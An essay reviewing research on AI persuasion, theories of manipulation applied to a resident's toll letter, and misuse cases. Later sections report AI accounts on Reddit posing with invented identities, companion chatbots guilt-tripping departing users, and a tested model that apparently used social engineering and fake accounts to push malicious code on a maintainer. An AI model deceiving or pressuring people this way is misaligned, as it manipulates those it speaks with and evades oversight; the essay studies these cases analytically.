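Participants gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude, and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had chatted about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and detected no effect of either conversation on how much they donated.

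This experiment is weaker evidence that information persuades people than the experiments on opinions are. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, and participants rated it higher than the canvassers for that. But they also rated it higher on every other technique the researchers asked about, and the largest gap was for helping them plan how to act. People who felt persuaded may have rated everything about the conversation more highly. The researchers also didn't repeat this experiment with a slowed-down model, so we can't tell whether Claude raised more money because it wrote more.

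### The case for confident wording

The best evidence that style contributes to AI persuasion comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was promoting, which was right for some questions and wrong for others.

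| Answer the persuader promoted | Quiz takers who chose it with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude used more maximisers, words of complete certainty such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and persuaders who used more of them had more success. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference could be explained by a given feature, maximisers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" made no clear difference to success.

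The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14, so the analysis can't rule out that Claude won mostly because it wrote more and that confident words played a minor part. The researchers didn't randomly vary any of these features, and they acknowledge that the effect linked to maximisers may come from something else in Claude's writing. In a follow-up experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 used maximisers even more often than Claude but had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders.

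The experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest the opposite. The AI used fewer maximisers and fewer hedges than people did, and adjusting for these words didn't reduce its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on policy, whereas many quiz questions were about trivia. Someone who doesn't know a trivia answer and has only a few sentences to go on may reasonably treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, but a councillor reading a detailed letter has more to judge by.

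The effect of confident wording may also fade with repetition. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, mainly when it argued for the wrong answer. Claude also repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did, which may have made its tactics easier to spot.

### Single messages and the average of older studies

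Most of this evidence comes from conversations, but the resident is writing a letter. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages on 25,982 Americans. The messages were 150 to 250 words long and written by 24 models. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points.

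The researchers then checked which features predicted how persuasive a model was. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language did not predict it. The only clear predictor was whether the model wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, and the best models of 2024 already did this every time.

This is evidence against some popular ideas about persuasive style, but it doesn't show that wording is unimportant. The analysis compared each model's average style, so it could easily miss a phrase that improves a particular letter. After allowing for the model and the issue, the persuasive effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point between models. The variation between messages could have come from their facts, their wording or both. Campaign advertisements in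 the archive described in the first section also vary in ways that their visible features barely explain.

Bai and colleagues found that messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuaded about as well as messages by ordinary people. The models' messages were more persuasive when readers thought the author used facts and logic and sounded dispassionate, while people's messages were more persuasive when the author seemed unique and original. Sounding dispassionate is a matter of tone, so facts may not fully explain the models' success. But readers may also describe an author as logical because they already find the message convincing.

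*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is practically zero. The experiments differed widely and included the quiz and the early GPT-3 messages, and two of the 12 comparisons measured only how effective a message seemed. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer results are a better guide to how persuasive models are in conversation. Still, the result suggests that writing fluent prose gave earlier models no general advantage over people.

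### Why these designs don't isolate phrasing

Telling a model to supply information changes both what it says and how it says it. The model probably cites more figures and writes more impersonally, and the gain of about 2.3 points over the plain instruction includes the effects of all these changes. Similarly, the moral reframing instruction replaces one set of arguments with another, so its poor result isn't evidence against gentle wording.

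Counting claims afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because an interested participant may keep talking and so receive more claims, which would make claims look more persuasive than they are. *Levers* avoided this by comparing averages across randomly assigned instructions. But an instruction that produces more claims can also produce a different tone, and researchers can't tell from the averages which of them changed people's minds.

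Argyle and colleagues tried to check that their four approaches differed only in presentation. They had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries looked similar across the approaches. But one-sentence summaries are too coarse to show that the content was the same, since "Immigration helps the economy" could summarise a text with ten statistics or with none. The researchers also say that the motivational interviews contained no new information or arguments, so the content of those interviews did differ from that of the other approaches.

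Those interviews shifted opinions about school teaching even though the model supplied no arguments, but they had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. So people can change their minds without new facts from the persuader, at least on some issues. The interviewees may have supplied their own reasons.

Most of GPT-4's approaches in the American experiments changed people's opinions, but in most cases they didn't lead people to see their opponents as more reasonable or worthy of respect. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their debate experiment, where tone and evidence improved how people saw their opponents but not how far they agreed with them. People's opinions and their views of opponents can evidently change independently, so a study that measures only one is a poor guide to the other.

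When researchers have kept the content roughly constant, changes in wording have mostly had small effects, as with the name "death tax" and the complaints that ChatGPT edited for clarity. AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers more than paragraphs people wrote on their own, but they also contained more information. The resident would therefore probably gain more from good new facts than from gentler phrasing, especially if the letter is already polite. But the experiments used different topics, scales and comparison groups, so we can't calculate how much more by subtracting one result from another.

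### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people identical claims in different wordings and then measured both their resistance and their later attitudes. Researchers could do this with the toll letter by writing a short and a long list of claims, then turning each list into a blunt letter and a gentle one. Residents would randomly receive one of the four letters or an unrelated text. Comparing blunt with gentle letters would show the effect of wording, and comparing short with long ones would show the effect of facts, on the same scale and for the same issue. It would also show whether wording matters more when a letter contains few facts.

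The results for a single pair of letters could differ by chance, so the researchers would need many rewrites and several issues besides the toll. Independent readers would have to look for claims that appear in only one version. Participants should also answer a factual question, such as whether drivers have to pay, to check that both wordings conveyed the same claim.

The researchers could measure resistance by asking participants to write down their thoughts as they read, then counting the counterarguments and the doubts about the writer. They could also ask how angry or pressured people felt, and let some participants stop reading whenever they liked. Everyone would rate the charge immediately and again a month later.

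The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings after allowing for people's earlier opinions. If *s* is 15 points, detecting a 1-point effect of wording takes about 3,500 people per group, and detecting half a point takes about 14,000. With about 1,650 people per group, roughly the number who saw each tone in the debate experiment, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect would be about 1.5 points. A small benefit from courtesy could therefore have gone unnoticed there. The *Levers* experiments had enough participants to detect much smaller effects, so the missing experiment is feasible.

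The answers would be more useful than a single score for persuasiveness, because each pattern of results has a different meaning.

| Result of gentle wording, compared with blunt | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fewer objections, but the same support a month later | People disagree more quietly |
| Fewer objections and more support a month later | Lower resistance may help the same facts persuade |
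| As many objections, but more support | Wording persuades in some way other than by lowering resistance |
| More support, but only among people who misunderstood the charge | The rewrite changed what people took the facts to be |

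## When avoiding disagreement becomes manipulation

If that experiment showed that the gentler letter won more support, councillors could still ask whether the resident had won it fairly. One simple way to decide is to look at the means a speaker uses. In a 2024 paper on persuasive generative AI, El-Sayed and colleagues count influence as rational persuasion if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and as manipulation if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Simon likewise describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

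This works better for whole arguments than for single words. Calling the toll a "contribution" gives readers no reason to support it, but doesn't quite misrepresent it either. Philosophers have proposed more exact accounts of manipulation, and four versions of the letter help compare them.

| Version | Wording | What the resident knows |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "I hope councillors will vote for the city-centre toll, though I can see why some might hesitate." | The resident means it |
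| Loaded word | "Councillors must vote for the city-centre contribution." | "Toll" puts people off |
| Hidden cost | "For just £5, each driver will help to pay for better buses." | Drivers pay £5 every weekday they drive in |
| Feigned doubt | "I changed my mind about the toll several times before deciding to support it." | The resident never had any doubts |

The courteous and loaded versions go on to state the full cost, as they did at the start. The other two have the faults shown.

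### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Persuaders openly offer reasons or incentives, and coercers openly remove every acceptable alternative, so in both cases people know what is happening and can decide accordingly. Manipulators interfere with the decision without people noticing, often by exploiting a bias or an emotional weakness. They must intend to hide their influence, but they don't have to say anything false.

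In one example, a man who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, although he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them, and he decides not to drink. The decision is better by his own standards, yet he would feel manipulated if he found out what they had done. Friends who waved a martini at him would be tempting him rather than manipulating him, because he could see what they were doing.

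Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. The father puts this pressure on her openly. Susser and colleagues reply that people who can't resist open pressure have been coerced, and that people who can resist it but don't have acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent with the definition, but many people would call the father manipulative and hesitate to call him coercive.

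Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether someone acted manipulatively would then depend on how alert the target was. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a separate category of "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate someone, whether or not they succeed.

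Nobody knows the reason behind every word they read, so it is also hard to say what has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and that hidden influence makes those assumptions wrong. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking. That guess would be wrong if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. Councillors assume that campaigners choose flattering words, so a campaigner who writes "contribution" hides little from them. An official who used the word in a leaflet that was supposed to explain the charge neutrally would hide more.

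### Influence that gets around deliberation

Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He offers eight versions of the definition and accepts that none covers every case. For law and policy, he prefers one that treats lies and deception as separate wrongs. (The next section deals with legal definitions.)

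This account works well for true statements framed to prevent careful thought. A doctor might tell a patient that a drug halves the yearly risk of a stroke, knowing that the risk would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and that these figures wouldn't impress the patient. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves many lives. But he doesn't consider all framing manipulative. Officials who say households will "lose" $1,000 a year by wasting energy, instead of "gain" $1,000 by saving it, still leave people able to weigh the amount.

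The main difficulty is deciding how broadly to define manipulation. Sunstein notes that talking down to someone shows little respect for their capacity to deliberate but isn't necessarily manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a wider problem for accounts that define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Hardly any everyday tactic is manipulative if manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, but even dressing up for a job interview is manipulative if any non-rational influence counts.

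In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein wrote that manipulation does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a moral judgement. Someone who tricks a kidnapper into releasing a hostage has presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as the situation required, so the trick wouldn't count as manipulation, although it plainly is.

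### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for what people believe, want and feel. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example because he gives Othello false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

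This account is attractive partly because it doesn't condemn emotional appeals as such. Noggle thinks it can be acceptable to make people more afraid of a danger they have underestimated. Similarly, a councillor who thinks of the £5 as money thrown away might judge the toll more accurately after reading that the council will "invest" it in buses.

Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether a state of mind is faulty. For Noggle, manipulators try to produce a state of mind that they consider faulty, while other philosophers apply an objective standard. By Noggle's test, a resident who sincerely sees the charge as a shared effort isn't manipulating anyone by calling it a "contribution", even if that view is wrong.

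Noggle's account has trouble with nagging and peer pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone until the parents give in hasn't necessarily given them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2020, Noggle extended his theory to cover such cases, arguing that this pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, and that acting this way is also a mistake. Susser and colleagues use the calorie articles against his account, and this example is harder for him to explain because the friends' trick moves the man closer to the ideals.

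### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. One test is whether they would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. A meditation app that sends reminders to show users why a break would do them good isn't manipulative, but one that sends them to keep people using the app, whatever the reason, is. Klenk's definition covers open guilt trips as well as hidden tricks.

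Klenk's account of manipulation also covers many ordinary cases, such as sellers who don't care whether customers see good reasons to buy, and parents who distract a small child instead of explaining. He accepts this because he uses the word neutrally and treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question. His position is consistent, but it means showing that a letter is manipulative doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

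A chatbot that drafts a dozen letters and keeps the one with the highest predicted support closely fits Klenk's description. That draft would score just as high if it won support without giving any reasons. Checking that the draft keeps its original meaning prevents some false statements but doesn't change how drafts are scored. Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them couldn't understand causes. This doubt is much less convincing now that models can explain which reasons bear on a decision. But choosing drafts by predicted support is careless in Klenk's sense, whatever the model understands.

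### Where the accounts disagree

None of these writers discusses the toll letter, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Courteous | Loaded word | Hidden cost | Feigned doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Probably not, in a campaigner's letter | Yes | Yes |
| Disrespect for deliberation | No | Perhaps mildly | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty belief, desire or emotion | No | Only if the resident thinks the word creates an undeserved impression | Yes | Yes |
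| Carelessness about reasons | Only if the resident chose it purely for its effect | Yes, if the resident chose it only to avoid a reaction | Yes | Yes |

Under each account, hiding the cost and pretending to doubt both count as manipulation. The feigned doubt conveys nothing false about the toll, but it could still mislead a councillor who knows every fact about it. The councillor would give the writer's support too much weight as evidence, because someone who has overcome doubts seems to have weighed both sides.

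The accounts disagree mostly about whether the writer's motives matter. Two residents could send the same courteous letter, one because councillors deserve politeness and the other because a chatbot predicted that it would score well. For Klenk, only the second resident acts manipulatively. Under the other accounts, there is no difference between the letters as long as the courtesy was accurate and open.

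In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas also focused on the speaker's aim, distinguishing speaking to reach an understanding from speaking to produce an effect. People who seek understanding make claims that others may challenge, and are prepared to defend or withdraw them. People who speak to produce an effect act strategically, treating agreement as a result to bring about. They can do this openly, as in haggling, but Habermas regarded it as manipulation when they deliberately disguise it as an attempt to reach understanding. The invented doubt is such a disguise. A request to make a letter "harder to disagree with" is also strategic, unless the resident would reconsider the toll after hearing a good objection.

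### Three questions to ask about a sentence

Barnhill suggests that people can often set aside the definition of manipulation and ask which feature of an influence seems wrong. A good first question about wording is whether it would still work if the reader knew why the writer chose it. The resident could admit, "I toned this down because my first draft was rude," without losing anything, but admitting "I wrote 'contribution' so that you wouldn't think of a toll" would probably defeat the purpose.

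Failing this test is a clear warning of manipulation, but passing it doesn't rule manipulation out. The father's guilt trip works even though his daughter knows what he is doing. Klenk also describes a Twitter user who knows that some of the people she follows are trying to provoke her, but gets angry anyway.

Persuasive wording may also hide something worth weighing. Sunstein gives the example of a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees. "For just £5" does much the same, because regular drivers will pay that every weekday. No letter can include everything, and even accurate nutrition labels may draw shoppers' attention to health and away from taste, so it is more useful to ask whether the writer left something out because it would change the reader's mind. Campaigners have some excuse for leaving out the opposing case, since councillors will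 also hear from the market traders. A chatbot advising one person in private has less excuse, because nobody else is there to challenge what it says.

Whether such wording is manipulative also depends on whether the respect or uncertainty is sincere. Sunstein imagines a girl who cries because her mother plans to miss her school play. If the girl is really upset, her mother learns something that should affect the decision. If she is pretending, she is deceiving and manipulating her mother. Similarly, a resident who can name a reason to hesitate, such as lost trade at the market, can honestly keep the phrase "I can see why some might hesitate" even if a chatbot supplied it. Otherwise, the resident should cut it.

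It is less clear what sincerity means when a chatbot speaks for itself. But users can check whether it acts as its words imply. If it says "I may be wrong", it should be wrong more often than when it sounds certain, and if it says it takes an objection seriously, the objection should be able to change its answer. (A similar check separates receptive wording from sycophancy.)

These questions don't detect every kind of pressure. A chatbot that made the same honest, polite request every evening could pass all three and still wear someone down.

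### In defence of tact

A writer has to choose some wording, and none is neutral. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and even when giving both figures has to say one first. "Toll", "charge" and "contribution" all have associations. So it may seem harmless for the resident to pick the word that readers mind least.

Blunt wording can distort judgement too. If a councillor votes against the toll because the word "must" in the resident's letter annoyed her, she is reacting to how the letter was written. In Noggle's terms, her anger may be an appropriate response to the wording but not to the policy, so a more tactful letter could help her judge the toll better.

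The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. His conclusion depends on using the word "manipulation" broadly, but he is right that social life would be difficult without such influence.

Tact may also help people hear reasons. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, start from the observation that people interpret evidence through background beliefs, so two people can disagree about a conclusion because they disagree about something else. In their simplest model, the size of the disagreement about the conclusion is

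*d* × |*a* − *b*|.

Here *a* and *b* are the probabilities the two people assign to a background belief after seeing the evidence, and *d* is how much that belief changes the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose the background belief is that the council will spend the money on buses. The resident and the councillor agree that the toll has an 80% chance of being worthwhile if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so *d* is 0.5. The resident is 90% sure that the council will keep its promise and the councillor is 40% sure, so their estimates of the chance that the toll is worthwhile differ by 25 percentage points. Now suppose the resident concedes that the council has broken promises before and drops to 70%. If this makes the councillor trust the resident's other evidence enough to rise to 60%, the difference falls to 5 points.

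Freeborn and colleagues compared this idea with 3,051 discussions on ChangeMyView. Concessions and empathy were associated with posters changing their minds, and direct challenges and deflection with posters keeping their views. In one example, the successful reply began by agreeing that more money makes people happier "beyond a point", then argued that enjoying one's work matters more once a person is comfortable. The reply contained a better argument as well as a concession, so it is hard to separate their effects.

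A language model labelled the strategies, and the researchers didn't control for topic or length. They also found a small negative association between success and the use of logic and evidence, but Dönmez and Falenska found that successful comments on the same forum were more likely to convey knowledge. The results suggest that concessions help, but don't establish that they do so by bringing background beliefs closer together.

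### What resistance is good for

Even if no wording is neutral, some choices of words can still be wrong. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He still does wrong if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. The resident has to use some word for the toll, but is still responsible for choosing a misleading one.

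The formula for disagreement also doesn't measure whether either person is right. If the council plans to spend the money on roads, a charming letter could still raise the councillor's trust to 90%, which would remove the disagreement but leave both people wrong. Freeborn and colleagues note that empathy lowers people's guard against unreliable or hostile speakers, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. A dishonest resident can benefit from a sympathetic sentence as much as an honest resident can.

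Counterarguing is one way people catch errors. A councillor who looks for objections to the toll letter may notice that its traffic figures come from a school holiday. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong partly because it replaces the choices of people who know their own situation with those of outsiders who probably don't. The councillor, for example, may know that no bus reaches the hospital in time for the night shift. If the wording discourages her from objecting, the resident may never find out.

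An invented example shows how tact can both help and harm. Suppose a councillor reads a batch of letters, some making a sound case and some containing a serious error. If the letters are blunt, she catches 60% of the flawed ones but rejects 25% of the sound ones out of irritation. If they are gentle, she argues with them less, so she rejects just 5% of the sound ones but catches only 30% of the flawed ones.

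| Letters | Wrong decisions if blunt | Wrong decisions if gentle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed, 80 sound | 28 (8 flawed accepted, 20 sound rejected) | 18 (14 flawed accepted, 4 sound rejected) |
| 60 flawed, 40 sound | 34 (24 flawed accepted, 10 sound rejected) | 44 (42 flawed accepted, 2 sound rejected) |

With these numbers, gentle wording improves her decisions as long as fewer than 40% of the letters are flawed. Above that, she decides better when she is irritated, because she scrutinizes the letters more. Politeness may not reduce real readers' scrutiny this much, but the example shows why courtesy that helps among honest neighbours can harm readers when it comes from strangers who may be trying to mislead them.

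Resistance is also an unreliable check on whether a claim is true, because people argue against true claims they dislike and bolster opinions they already hold. A model should therefore avoid irritating people without discouraging scrutiny. For example, "Please tell me if you think the traffic figures are wrong" is polite and invites an objection.

### What changes when a model chooses the words

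A model can make it harder for many readers at once to notice that a term is disputed. When residents write their own letters about a fee, some call it a "toll", some a "charge" and a few a "contribution", so a councillor who reads them all can see that they disagree about the name. If most residents use the same chatbot and it prefers "contribution", she may no longer notice the disagreement. Noels and colleagues point out that models can also hold tailored conversations with many people without costs rising in proportion.

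Campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a model, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The saving should be larger where people come to the chatbot themselves, since nobody has to pay to reach them.

Susser and colleagues worry most about hidden influence that targets each person's weaknesses, which digital platforms can learn from people's behaviour. So far, the large British experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to a model's persuasive effect. But a model can have an advantage even without information about a reader's weaknesses, because it can compare dozens of drafts before the reader sees one, and the reader may have no practice in spotting the patterns it tends to use.

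This difference in skill matters more when people treat the model as an adviser. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Readers expect advocacy from a campaign letter, but someone who asks a chatbot whether the toll is a good idea expects help thinking it through. Wording that would be fair in the letter may therefore be unfair in the chatbot's answer.

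It can also be hard to find anyone who intended the manipulation. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a screen and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as requiring an intention to hide the influence, so this might not count. Other philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Blaming careless designers seems more useful for chatbots, since developers can detect such patterns more easily than users can.

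Hiding a model's role in writing a letter causes a further problem, because readers use the letter's tone as evidence about its writer. A careful concession used to suggest that the writer had spent time thinking about the other side. A model can add one in a second, so a concession is now weaker evidence of that thought, even when a resident did think hard. The number of letters can also mislead councillors if they assume that each one took its sender an evening to write.

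Using a hidden writer isn't always manipulative. Most people know that politicians have speechwriters, so a polished speech doesn't mislead them about who wrote it. On Susser and colleagues' account, whether it is manipulative depends on what readers can reasonably assume, and those assumptions are changing. As councillors come to expect that people use chatbots to write letters, undisclosed AI writing will mislead them less, but they will also be able to infer less about the person who signed a letter from its courtesy or expressions of doubt.

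## Misuse and the safeguards against it

Residents who hide a chatbot's help usually still mean what their letters say, but other people use the same tools to hide who they are or what they want. A sender may use a model against the reader, as in fraud, covert political messaging or a high-pressure sales pitch. The company that operates a chatbot, or the model itself, may also influence the person using it. The right safeguard depends on who is exerting the influence. A developer can train its model to refuse fraudsters, but that doesn't protect users from a developer that wants to keep them talking.

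### Fraud and false identities

State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, according to *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit more people, and of influence operations using it to write quickly in many languages. AI provided volume, fluency and convincing false identities in these cases, but none of them shows that a particular phrasing persuaded anyone.

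Fraudsters send phishing emails to trick people into clicking a link. Fred Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024 that 54% of volunteers clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% of volunteers clicked a link in ordinary phishing emails. The experiment had only 101 participants. The AI system had looked up each of them online, so relevant details as well as wording contributed to its success. Still, clumsy language used to be a common warning sign of fraud, and a language model easily removes it.

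### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-documented case of covert persuasion by language models was a research project at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to argue with people on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum described earlier, without telling the users or moderators. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they circulated anonymously, explains the method.

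For each post, the system drafted 16 replies. Another model compared them in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. This is the draft-and-select process from the section on how models produce persuasive wording, with a model as the judge. The process included no check on whether what the reply said about its supposed author was true.

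The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply and counted how often the poster awarded a delta, the forum's sign of a changed view.

| Replies | What the models had to work with | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
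| Style-matched | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Other users' direct replies | (comparison) | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made no clear difference, as in the large British experiments. The style-matched replies did about half as well as the others, so the models didn't succeed by sounding like the forum's most convincing regulars. But this gap may not be due to style alone, because a single fine-tuned model wrote the style-matched replies and a mix of three models wrote the rest.

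The accounts' lead over human users may be overstated. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the posters had deleted the others. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Assuming three groups of similar size, the accounts earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. If the deleted posts would have earned none, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or under 7%. This rough lower limit is still more than twice the human rate. However, a delta shows only what someone said in public on one day, and nobody asked these people later what they believed.

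The forum's moderators reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. It found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which the model did not have.

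Jaidka and Ahmed also found open disagreement in 93% of the comments and some concession or agreement in 73%, so at least 66% contained both. Advice on receptive writing recommends much the same combination. But these accounts had no views to concede, and they often used an invented life story to support what they said. This misleads readers in the same way as the feigned doubt in the previous section's example. A model labeled the comments, and the researchers compared the results with earlier studies of the forum rather than with human replies in the same discussions. The experiment also had no group of posts that received only replies without false identities, so it can't show how many of the deltas were due to the lies.

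According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, as reported in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Readers who judged the comments by their text apparently missed accounts that a platform could detect, perhaps because the platform can also see how accounts behave.

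The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts, and the team decided not to publish. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University wrote on Bluesky that her biggest worry was that people may stop using the forum for what it is good at if they can't trust that they are talking to a person.

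### When the operator or the model does the persuading

Some companies profit when users find it hard to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 user goodbyes to popular companion chatbots. Around four in ten received a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for going. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Wording that provokes reactance can therefore still benefit an operator whose goal is attention, because users who stay to argue keep sending messages.

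A model can also start persuading people when nobody has asked it to. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was given a technical challenge and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI, which ran the test, says the model used social engineering to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. In its October 2026 account, the institute adds that the model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, and that no harm resulted. As on Reddit, the deception was mostly about who was speaking and how many people were involved. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

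### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

Models now out-persuade champion debaters in experiments, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use similar ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were as persuasive in the world as they are in experiments, we would see the effects by now.

His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of it. If the advertisements had swung voters late, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because a party can lose for many reasons, and an advertisement counts as AI-generated if a model made the pictures, even if people chose every argument in it.

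Tadepalli cites a campaign that reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its text-message chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Suppose such a campaign texts 100,000 people. About 1,700 reply, and between 170 and 340 stay for an hour. Even if each of those who stayed moved by 10 points, roughly the average in the large British experiments, average opinion among all 100,000 would move by only 0.017 to 0.034 points, too little for any poll to detect. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive in a campaign as it was in the laboratory without having a detectable effect on the result.

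Simon similarly thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That part of the argument is less convincing, because in the most persuasive of the British conversations, people who disagreed at the start moved further than average, although they also had further to move.

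Covert foreign campaigns have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Tadepalli notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Known cases may make AI persuasion look weaker than it is, because well-worded influence is hard to observe and investigators mostly find the clumsy operations. The Zurich accounts posted for four months and gained over 10,000 Reddit reputation points, and the public learned about them only after the researchers had told the moderators. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also suggests that experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try. Linch considers the Zurich experiment more realistic because it was unfair, as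 people who misuse AI will be too. Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects and places AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between an average person and an average professional.

People may not notice hidden influence, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. It also isn't evidence that hidden influence is widespread, because we would expect the same if there were none. Campaigns could answer part of the question by withholding their chatbot from a random share of voters and comparing the two groups afterwards.

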